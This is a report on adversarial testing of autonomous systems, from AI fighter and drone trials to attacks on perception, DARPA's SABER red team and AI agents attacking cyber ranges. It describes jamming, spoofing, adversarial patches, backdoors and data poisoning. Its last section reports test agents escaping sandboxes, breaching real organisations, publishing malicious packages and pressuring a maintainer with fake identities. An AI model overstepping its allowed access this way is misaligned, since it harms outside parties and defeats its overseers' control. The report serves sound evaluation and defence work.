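DARPA (2024) presented the flights as the first of their kind in the air and as a foundation for trusted cooperation between people and machines. The human pilot was there to make the demonstration realistic, and there is no public sign that he was free to do whatever might beat the software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists "non-cooperative adversaries" and real-world sensors among the things the X-62A lacked. Without such sensors, the software presumably received the F-16's position over a data link. If so, the human pilot could not have hidden from the software or deceived it about his position.

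A later series of X-62A flights was much closer to an adversarial test, although it had no enemy aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 that tested Guardrails, software that keeps an aircraft inside set safety limits. A human pilot flew the X-62A and, at some test points, tried to break those limits. The testers had defined failure beforehand, and Guardrails passed all 14 test points. However, the software limited a person's flying and did not make its own tactical decisions.

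### The Gripen E flights

In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested an AI program called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur is designed for combat beyond visual range, where pilots track each other with sensors and fire missiles. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the project.

Saab reported three flights of a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June. Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot on board could take control. On the third flight, Centaur's opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two tests ran "via a simulator". The Gripen E may have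 been real in those tests and only the opponent simulated, but the accounts don't make this clear.

The third flight was harder for the software than AlphaDogfight in one respect, because Centaur tracked the Gripen D with real sensors and had to deal with whatever they missed or got wrong. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E*, a reprint of Saab's statement, adds that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft. They also switched off Centaur's data from command and control to test how well it performed without them.

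Saab said its aim was to explore how trustworthy AI could help against future threats, and it planned to use the flight data to train Centaur further, so the flight was a developmental test. The testers removed the command data to make Centaur's task harder, so this difficulty did not come from the opponent. Saab did not announce a score or the number of engagements. It also did not explain how freely the Gripen D's pilot could choose his tactics, which would matter more than a score.

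### Drone races against champions

Drone racing gives a clearer measure of performance, because the first drone to finish wins. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small racing drone that flies itself using only onboard sensors and computing. Swift raced three human champions, two of whom had won international leagues. Both sides flew real drones through the same gates at the same time. The pilots had a week to practise on the course.

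Swift won 15 of the 25 races and had a winning record against each of the three pilots, taking five of nine races against one, four of seven against another and six of nine against the third. Most of its defeats followed a collision with a gate or the other drone. These results are much more informative than a 5–0 score from a simulator because the races involved real drones, aerodynamics and crashes, and Swift lost often enough to show how it could be beaten.

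Even so, the pilots were trying to fly faster than Swift, not to make it fail. Nobody deliberately moved a gate, shone a light into its camera or flew a drone across its path. Swift also flew for the fastest time whether it was ahead or behind, while a person with a comfortable lead could slow down to avoid a crash. An opponent who wanted to beat Swift by any means could have tried to exploit this. The races were well suited to what Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to show, which was that an autonomous drone could reach the level of professional pilots.

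In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi. It then beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament. According to the university, the drone used a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. It won at a public competition, whereas Swift had flown on a course set up for research. But pilots race each opponent only a few times in a knockout, so they had little time to find a weakness in the drone.

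### The Marines who walked up to a robot

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a test of a robot that DARPA engineers had built to detect approaching people. The engineers spent six days training it while Marines walked around in front of it. Then they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and asked the Marines to reach it from a long way off without being detected.

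All eight people approached the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked towards the robot disguised in branches stripped from a fir tree. The system failed to detect them because it had learned to recognise people walking, and none of them looked like a person walking.

This was an informal adversarial test. The Marines didn't need to understand the system's software. They had a simple goal, could use almost any method and had watched the engineers train the system for a week.

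Scharre's account relies on what a DARPA official, Phil Root, told him, and it doesn't include error rates or details of the sensors. The test covered only perception, because the system detected people but did not decide how to respond to them. A human guard would probably have noticed people giggling inside a cardboard box, but nobody tested a guard for comparison. The engineers could also have retrained the system on boxes and somersaults, then repeated the test with the same eight people to see how they adapted.

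### The trials compared

| Trial | Environment | Runs | Opponent | Rules and information | Result | Could the opponent practise and adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulator | 5 fights | One F-16 pilot | Simplified guns only; exact data on both aircraft | Software won 5–0 | Watched earlier fights; changed tactics between rounds |
| X-62A, 2023 | Real aircraft | 21 flights in the series; number of fights with the F-16 undisclosed | Crewed F-16 | Staged build-up with safety pilots; software lacked real-world sensors | No score announced | Not described |
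| Gripen E, 2025 | Real aircraft | 1 flight against a real opponent; number of engagements not announced | Crewed Gripen D | Long-range combat; software used real sensors | No score announced | Not described |
| Swift, 2023 | Real drones on a course | 25 races | Three champions | Same course; both sides relied on onboard cameras, and Swift also on motion sensors | Software won 15–10 | A week of practice; could adapt between races |
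| Delft drone, 2025 | Real drones at a competition | A knockout tournament | Three former champions | Same course; software used one camera | Software won | Little time to adapt within a knockout |
| Marines | Real robot outdoors | 8 people | US Marines | Almost any way of approaching unseen | People won 8–0 | Spent six days around the system; chose their own methods |

The software did best when the task was narrow and the rules limited what people could do, and worst when people could choose almost any approach. The trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this freedom caused the difference. For example, one tested a detection system and another a fighter program. But the pattern fits KataGo's defeat by an opponent trained to beat it.

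### Uncrewed fighters in the exercises of 2026

Larger uncrewed fighters began to take part in military exercises in 2026. In June, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat flew with F-35s, F-15EXs and other crewed aircraft in Valiant Shield, an exercise in the western Pacific. According to the company's account, relayed in ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft in Valiant Shield* (2026), the aims were to test how well the MQ-28 worked with other aircraft and to refine tactics. Boeing called the exercise a milestone, but the account does not identify any opponent the MQ-28 faced or include combat results.

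In July the US Air Force announced an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada with the YFQ-44A Fury, one of the two designs in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Crews serviced and refuelled the aircraft, loaded dummy missiles and sent it up again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). It flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in "simulated scenarios". The Air Force did not say whether these included an enemy or, if so, whether a person controlled that enemy.

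This omission matters because the Air Force's operational testers were there to collect data. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that test teams can use such exercises to support decisions about fielding aircraft "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. The exercise could provide good evidence on how many people it takes to keep a Fury flying from a remote base, but it could provide evidence on how the aircraft fights only if it faced an opponent.

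Trevithick (2026) reported on 15 September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that the Air Force also planned to use these aircraft in Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. An officer in the unit that operates them said in September that the aircraft had not yet taken part in a real large-force exercise. Two Furies and two YFQ-42 Vengeances have since flown from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base to practise with crewed fighters, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*.

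The Air Force has confirmed that the aircraft are taking part in Emerald Flag, but the available reports do not identify their opponents or show how they performed. The exercise has usually focused on airborne networks and command systems, so the aircraft could complete all their planned tasks without facing a pilot who is free to try to beat them.

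## How are jamming, deception and attacks on the AI brought into a test?

An enemy may be able to beat an autonomous system just by jamming its radio signals, hiding from its cameras or tampering with its training data. Testers have to reproduce such attacks without disrupting airliners' navigation or contaminating software that troops will later use, so they often reproduce only part of an attack.

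### What an enemy can disturb

An enemy can interfere with an autonomous system's sensors, receivers and radio links, and with the learned model (software that derived its rules from training data) that interprets the sensor data. An enemy can also corrupt mission data that engineers may later use to retrain the model.

| Target | Interference | In simulation | By injected signals or data | In the open air |
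|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Noise or false signals | Shows how the software copes with a lost or false position | Tests the real receiver | Tests receiver, antenna and moving vehicle together |
| Radio links | Lost or late messages | Shows what the system does without orders | Tests real radios through cables | Adds terrain and other transmitters |
| Cameras | Camouflage, decoys, glare, printed patterns | Uses artificial images | Tests the perception software but not the camera | Needed for real light, distance and angle |
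| Radar | Noise or false echoes | Uses a model of the radar | Tests the real radar | Adds real terrain and weather |
| Learned model | Misleading inputs or hidden tampering | Works well, because the real model can run on a desk | Works well, for the same reason | Shows whether an enemy could deliver the attack |
| Retraining data | Corrupted examples | Works well in a copy of the training system | Works well, for the same reason | Needed if the enemy alters the scene that the sensors record |

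Jamming covers satellite signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. A simulator can delete or shift the drone's position reading to show whether the drone turns back, circles or wanders off. It can't reliably show when the real receiver would lose the signal. To find that out, testers can feed artificial satellite signals and interference into the receiver through a cable. This bypasses the antenna, which on some drones can suppress interference from a particular direction. A shielded chamber lets testers include the antenna, but the drone can't fly a route inside it.

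Jamming in the open air is hard to contain because satellite signals are weak. A receiver on the ground gets about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts from a GPS satellite. With nothing in the way, a one-watt jammer 100 kilometres away would deliver about 160 times as much power. Receivers can tolerate some interference, so an airliner at that distance might be unaffected, but testers can't assume it will be.

Lost radio links are easier to imitate because a simulator, or a device between two real radios, can drop and delay messages. In open-air tests, testers usually have to keep the safety link working, so they can't test the loss of every link unless an onboard monitor, such as TACE's Watchdog, can keep the drone inside the range.

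Testers can insert false objects into sensor data, as they do with simulated aircraft. They can also deceive a real radar with a device that returns a delayed copy of the radar's pulse. The pulse travels out and back, so each microsecond of delay adds about 150 metres to the apparent distance. A camouflage net or printed pattern looks different as the light and viewing angle change, so testers eventually have to try it outdoors. Outdoor tests of this kind are much easier to arrange than jamming because they don't require permission to transmit.

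The learned model is the easiest part of the system to attack in a laboratory, but some attacks on it are nearly impossible to detect. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) explains that ordinary performance tests can expose an attack that makes a model worse overall. They can miss a backdoor, because testers can't try every possible trigger. The National Academies also warn that ordinary break-ins to software and networks may be a larger risk than these newer attacks.

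To test how corrupted retraining data affects a model, testers can alter some examples in a copy of the training system, retrain the model and compare it with a version trained on clean data. They need a vehicle only if the enemy corrupts the data from outside the system, perhaps by leaving decoys where a drone will film them.

### The stop sign, and what a car does with it

The best-known physical attack on perception used an altered stop sign. DARPA said people could still read the sign easily, but machine-learning software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The National Academies trace the example to a 2017 paper by Eykholt and colleagues on image classification. DARPA also predicted that a self-driving car would accelerate through the stop sign, inferring the whole car's behavior from an error by its classifier.

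DARPA used the example to explain the need for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to defend learned models. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's researchers produced a virtual testbed called Armory and a dataset for studying how well printed patches work against object detectors in the real world. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

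A classifier's mistake may not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection could still leave the complete system's behaviour unchanged.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a camera takes 20 images a second and the tracking software accepts a stop sign after detecting it in any three of them. If an attack hides the sign in 70 per cent of images at random, the software will still accept it within one second about 96 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a pattern that fools the software in one image will probably fool it in the next.

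*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) traces where such attacks fail. In its simulations, cars shared sensor data and an attacker falsified some of it to shift another vehicle's apparent position. Some runs ended in collisions, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. In other cases the attack came to nothing, for different reasons:

- The tracking software absorbed almost all of a very small shift.
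- The attacker altered only every other frame, so the victim's software could find the blocking vehicle in an untouched one. At the closest point, the car was 1.86 seconds from a collision.
- The false data got through the perception and prediction software, but the other vehicle was far enough ahead that the victim safely held its speed of 23.2 km/h.

A deception is more dangerous if it lasts until the car has to act. *RACF* (2026) describes physical trials in which the attack begins after the car has steadily detected a stop sign and continues while it should be braking. The car passes only if it brakes to a stop within a set distance. This is a better measure for a mission than the share of misread images because it relates the length of the attack to the time the car has left to stop.

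### Testing whole vehicles

Testers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors detect next, to find out how an attack affects driving. An open-loop test uses fixed recordings, so the car's mistakes have no consequences. *ReasonBreak* (2026) ran closed-loop tests of attacks on driving models that combine vision and language. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which part of the system they targeted.

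A few runs in *ReasonBreak* were already unsafe without an attack, and altering the inputs sometimes pushed the car off the path that would have led to its original accident. Testers therefore also need to run every scenario without the attack. Otherwise they may blame the attack for a collision that would have happened anyway, or miss one that it prevented by chance.

An attack can also make a mission fail without making the driving look abnormal. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attacked learned driving models in software. At one crossing, the strongest attack raised a simple model's average error in predicting its final position about 80-fold, from 0.066 to 5.301. The predicted paths often stayed smooth even when they left the lane. A runtime monitor that checked only for violent manoeuvres would miss such a failure, though one that enforced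 a boundary might catch it.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests whether an attacker can steer a car to a destination of the attacker's choosing. It combines a closed-loop driving benchmark with a small model car that follows an attacking vehicle's lead, and measures how much of the attacker's route the victim follows and whether the victim's driving still looks normal. A test that counted only collisions could miss such an attack, for example if a supply truck were led to the enemy without crashing.

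The right measure of an attack's effect depends on the mission. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records how much of the route a car completes, along with collisions, departures from the road and long stops. It treats freezing as a low-severity disruption and leaving the road as more serious. That ranking makes sense for civilian traffic, but an enemy might want a military truck to stop on an exposed road.

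Evidence from full-size vehicles is scarcer. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests of an automated vehicle on a closed road, in two scenarios that a computer search had generated in simulation. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. In the other, a scooter sped up as the vehicle turned left across its path, and the vehicle failed to change course in nine of 15 runs. These failures occurred even though the testers had limited the vehicle's speed for safety.

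This is good evidence that the two simulated scenarios reveal physical risks for this vehicle, though the paper calls it definitive. The testers did not tamper with the vehicle's sensors or software, so the result shows the danger of awkwardly timed road users, which is a different problem from an altered sign.

### DARPA's standing red team

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme responds to a lack of field evidence about attacks on AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could examine the AI. According to DARPA's *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to military systems is largely unknown.

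An earlier trial, held in South Australia in late 2023, weakens the broadest version of this claim. Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, reports that Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on American and British robotic ground vehicles. A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming" of autonomous and AI systems. But Cooper gives no results and doesn't mention attacks designed for a particular learned model. DARPA's premise is therefore more convincing for attacks on the models themselves than for jamming.

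*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a plan to build a red team that the Pentagon could keep using and updating. Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, wants the team to combine physical deception, attacks on learned models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. He identifies eight points where it could attack, from the scene that supplies training data to the finished model in the field. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone.

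Testing these attacks together matters because one can prepare for another. In the planned drone exercise, electronic warfare removes the human operator's control, and the red team then manipulates the data that the drone's software relies on. A jamming test alone might show the drone switching smoothly to autonomous flight, while a camera test alone might leave an operator free to correct the drone. Neither would show how the drone behaves when its data is manipulated and no operator can intervene.

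The 24-month plan has two nine-month exercises, the first with an autonomous ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Each has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds several details that affect what the experiments could show:

- Each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the red team has to deal with several sensors at once.
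- The red team gets different levels of access to the target, from "white-box" (full access) to "hidden-box".
- The experiments include poisoned data pipelines, but DARPA doesn't guarantee that the defending team will train on the red team's data.
- The red team shares its findings with the defenders, though improving the defences is outside the programme.

One bidder, in a question in the FAQ, assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, reports that RACER vehicles can drive without GPS or pre-made maps. If SABER uses one, jamming GPS would probably achieve little, and the red team would have to mislead the cameras and laser scanner.

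### How SABER keeps score

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C),

where P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on normalized scales, and the three weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 8 metres per second and an attack slows it to 4, P is 0.5. A lower P, T or C raises R. The plan calls for R to rise above its starting value by 10, 20 and 40 per cent in successive experiments.

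The red team could meet these targets without doing more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.6. If the team cuts T and C to about 0.34 each, R rises by 40 per cent while the vehicle loses no more speed than before. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but anyone who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is needs P reported separately.

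For the drone, Bastian's slides use the mission failure rate as the numerator in the fraction for P. Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score when its attacks made more missions fail. He probably meant the success rate under attack, which would fit the formula.

Companies were still joining SABER in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. No SABER exercise or result appears to have been made public by early October 2026. Exercises may have taken place anyway, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication. So far, SABER shows what DARPA thinks is missing, but its premise hasn't been publicly tested.

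### Finding somewhere to jam

Bastian told prospective bidders in March 2025 that the Pentagon had no testing ground where future AI red teams could combine computer, physical and digital attacks. Most small drone companies also had nowhere to fly their drones while someone jammed them.

*Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, invited five companies to test drones and radios at a range near Fort Wainwright against equipment meant to jam their navigation and control links. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before.

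The drones struggled at first to follow their routes and keep track of targets, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was immature. Several companies had improved their systems by the end, which was part of the purpose, since DIU wanted to see whether engineers could come back the next day with a better solution. Changing the drones from day to day is a sensible way to develop them, but it makes the test a poor measure of how much jamming reduces performance. A few flights with the jammers off after each change would help to separate the effect of jamming from that of immature technology.

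DIU had also set up a Range Strike Group that summer to improve access to test space. One of its first tasks was to identify the rules that limit that access. Anyone who wants to interfere with GPS or communications signals has to follow the radio-use policies of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. In late July the group was still defining the problem, and it planned to draft recommendations and then find Pentagon offices to carry them out. Project G.I., a separate DIU competition meant to help small units whose communications are poor or disrupted, offered selected companies a live demonstration with military operators.

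### Camouflage against drones in Florida

Camouflage and decoys don't transmit, so testers can use them on ranges where they couldn't jam GPS. The US Air Force used both on a large scale at VAPOR 26.1, the spring 2026 event in Florida where small drones were the enemy. The defences included commercial products for obstructing visual, infrared and thermal reconnaissance.

The drones appear to have been under human control, since EIN Presswire credits "skilled operators" with reproducing realistic reconnaissance and attack flights and does not mention autonomy. The account doesn't report how often the operators found their targets or which measures worked best.

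Even good results from VAPOR might not apply to an autonomous drone. A person may notice that a decoy truck has left no tracks in the grass, while a learned model may accept the decoy because its outline is right. A printed pattern that confuses the model might also draw a person's attention. Testers could run the recorded video from such flights through target recognition software and compare its detections with the operators'. They would still need to fly an autonomous drone against the same camouflage, because a recording can't show whether the drone would go back for another look after a doubtful detection.

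## Who plays the opponent when the system under test is a software agent?

A software agent on a computer network can attack or defend, and its opponent is whoever plays the other role. Testers run these contests in a cyber range, a closed network that imitates an organisation's network, with servers, user accounts and security tools.

Most of the ranges described here consist of virtual machines, programs that behave like separate computers. They run real operating systems with real flaws, so an agent can try almost anything it could try on an ordinary network. Other, more abstract ranges just record which computers the attacker controls and offer a short list of actions, so an agent again can't try tactics that the simulation leaves out.

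A capture-the-flag challenge is a simpler test than a cyber range. The agent has to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag", usually by exploiting one or two weaknesses. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that a range should closely resemble the systems testers care about, and be complicated enough that the agent has to backtrack or use something it found in one part of the network to get into another.

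As in drone tests, the opponent can be absent, scripted, learned or human. If the system under test attacks a network that nobody defends, it faces only fixed obstacles. A scripted defender might lock any account after five wrong passwords. A learned defender chooses its own responses, and so does one that runs on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and can also write commands and read the results. A human defender is a live agent with virtual equipment.

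### "The Last Ones"

Some of the best-known results come from ranges with no opponent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called "The Last Ones". It imitates a company network on which the attacker already has a foothold. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records the first complete attack, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a higher one might have produced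 more successes.

Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. Its 3 completions in 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control equipment that no model had completed before, are better evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the range.

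However, these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attacker could score as well as a quiet one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

This gap matters more as attackers improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found a sharp increase in GPT-6 Astra's overall capability. But the model's score for evasion, presumably the ability to avoid detection, was 52 per cent, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A test range without defenders would show the overall increase but not that evasion had barely improved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*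 recommends testing attackers in environments with active defenders.

AISI said in April that it planned to do this, and in May that it was adding active defences. In July, it wrote that its ranges still lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. Its August incident report mentions a new range but doesn't describe any defenders, so it is unclear whether AISI has added any.

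In a separate experiment, AISI had models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own computing platform that had the same detection systems and defences. Every model found something worth fixing. This setup is more realistic than an undefended range, but a detection system is an opponent only if a person or program acts on its alerts.

### Adding a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without a defender. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked for 60 minutes at a time. When there was a defender, a second language-model agent tried to stop the attack by closing entry points and responding to intrusions.

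Without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a network of six computers and 20 of 30 flags on a network of 30. A defender on the main web server reduced these totals only to four and 18, because other servers had the same flaw. With a defender on every computer, or a single defender controlling them all, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

On the larger network, the successful defenders changed the firewalls to make every server unreachable. This kept the attacker out, but it would also have kept out the company's staff and customers. The defenders still got full marks because the score counted only flags. A better test would include simulated users doing ordinary work and deduct marks whenever the defender blocked them.

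The defenders also started with administrator passwords and detailed knowledge of the network. A company's security staff would have both, so the advantage is realistic. But quickly locking down a network is easier than removing an intruder who is already established.

Results on two more complex commercial ranges were mixed. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a company scenario, the defender cut the number of compromised computers by 45 per cent and slowed the attack to a third of its earlier speed. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times sooner in the company scenario, but the attacker still took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender, partly because the model locked itself out.

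Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for a security company and the supplier of the commercial ranges, so they have an interest in showing that such tests are useful. Small differences in their scores also mean little, since in one arrangement the attacker captured 21 flags against a defender and 20 without one.

One argument for ranges with agents on both sides is that they will stay challenging, because better models will improve the defence as well as the attack. This is plausible, but in many of the accompanying tests the same model played both sides, which could hide a shared weakness, as self-play did for KataGo. Testers could reduce this risk by using a different model, or a person, as the opponent.

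### A learned attacker against automated defenders

The system under test can also be the defender. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tests defenders in CAGE Challenge 4, one of the more abstract ranges. Bastian also manages DARPA's SABER programme, and DARPA partly funded the work.

Five coordinated software defenders protected different parts of a simulated company network, in runs of up to 500 steps. When a defender detected malicious files on a computer, it restored the computer and removed the attacker. The attacking agent had two parts:

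- **A planner**, which was a language model, set an objective every 20 steps, or sooner if an action failed. It chose a target, a type of action and how much risk to take.
- **A controller** chose one of ten actions at every step, such as scanning a computer, breaking into it or waiting. It learned through reinforcement learning, while the planner's language model stayed unchanged.

The controller's reward at each step was

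reward = environment + progress + constraint + alignment.

In the controller's reward, the environment term was the negative of the defenders' reward. The progress term gave points for advancing the attack, including five for breaking into a computer. The constraint term penalised actions taken in the wrong order. The alignment term gave one point for following the planner and deducted 0.3 for departing from it. The controller could therefore gain by ignoring the plan when it had a good chance of breaking in.

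Each attacker played 200 runs. Shaikh and colleagues counted the runs in which it broke into at least one computer beyond its starting point.

| Attacker | Successful runs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B planner with controller | 200 (100%) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B planner with controller | 188 (94%) |
| QwQ-32B, the best language model alone | 60 (30%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 (1%) |
| Controller alone | 0 (0%) |

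The combined attacker found ways past these defenders. In another version, the Qwen3 planner wrote notes on each run for use in the next. It succeeded in 199 runs with 541 attack actions, compared with 3,559 for the version without notes. A real attacker might prefer the version with notes, because break-ins leave files that defenders can find.

The comparison with the simpler attackers is weaker. The controller learned from thousands of practice runs, while the language models on their own had none in this network. The controller alone scored zero and repeated one scouting action almost endlessly. But Shaikh and colleagues had designed the rewards for the combined system and did not adjust them for the controller alone, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning needs a planner.

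The success measure is also easy to meet, because a run counted as a success for the attacker even if the defenders restored the computer immediately afterwards. The defenders could react during a run, but Shaikh and colleagues did not retrain them against the new attacker. The attack has not been tested outside this simulation.

### People in the same range

Public results from tests that pit a person against an AI agent in the same range are hard to find. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite two related efforts. In one, researchers explored using language models to automate a defending team's work in Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence exercise. In the other, a team of AI agents called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers and outperformed nine of ten human participants.

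Like the drone races, the ARTEMIS trial measured performance, not resistance to an opponent. BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents* reports another comparison, from the training company Hack The Box, in which human attackers did far better than AI agents on problems with many steps. The company was launching its own cyber range, and the comparison predates AISI's April 2026 results.

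In July 2026, an attacking agent from one of AISI's tests had an unplanned but well-documented encounter with the human maintainer of a piece of public software.

### When agents reached real systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had gone beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, but intended to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. Instead, the agents exchanged messages, got online and searched other organisations' systems for answers to the test.

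Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

The test encouraged this behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

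Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed chances to stop the breach. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, later examined the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their review does not independently check the earlier warnings.

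OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models gained unauthorised access to real organisations in six of those runs. The prompts described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment, supplied by Irregular, had a working connection.

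In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems. It recognised that they were real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. In its written reasoning, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was part of the simulation. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

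AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against misuse that the models' developers had built in. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July.

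| Organisation | Main causes it identifies | Changes made or under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models that cheated and persisted with apparently impossible tasks; missing safeguards in internal tests; poor handling of early warnings | Stronger isolation; monitoring of models' written reasoning; staff must pause activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
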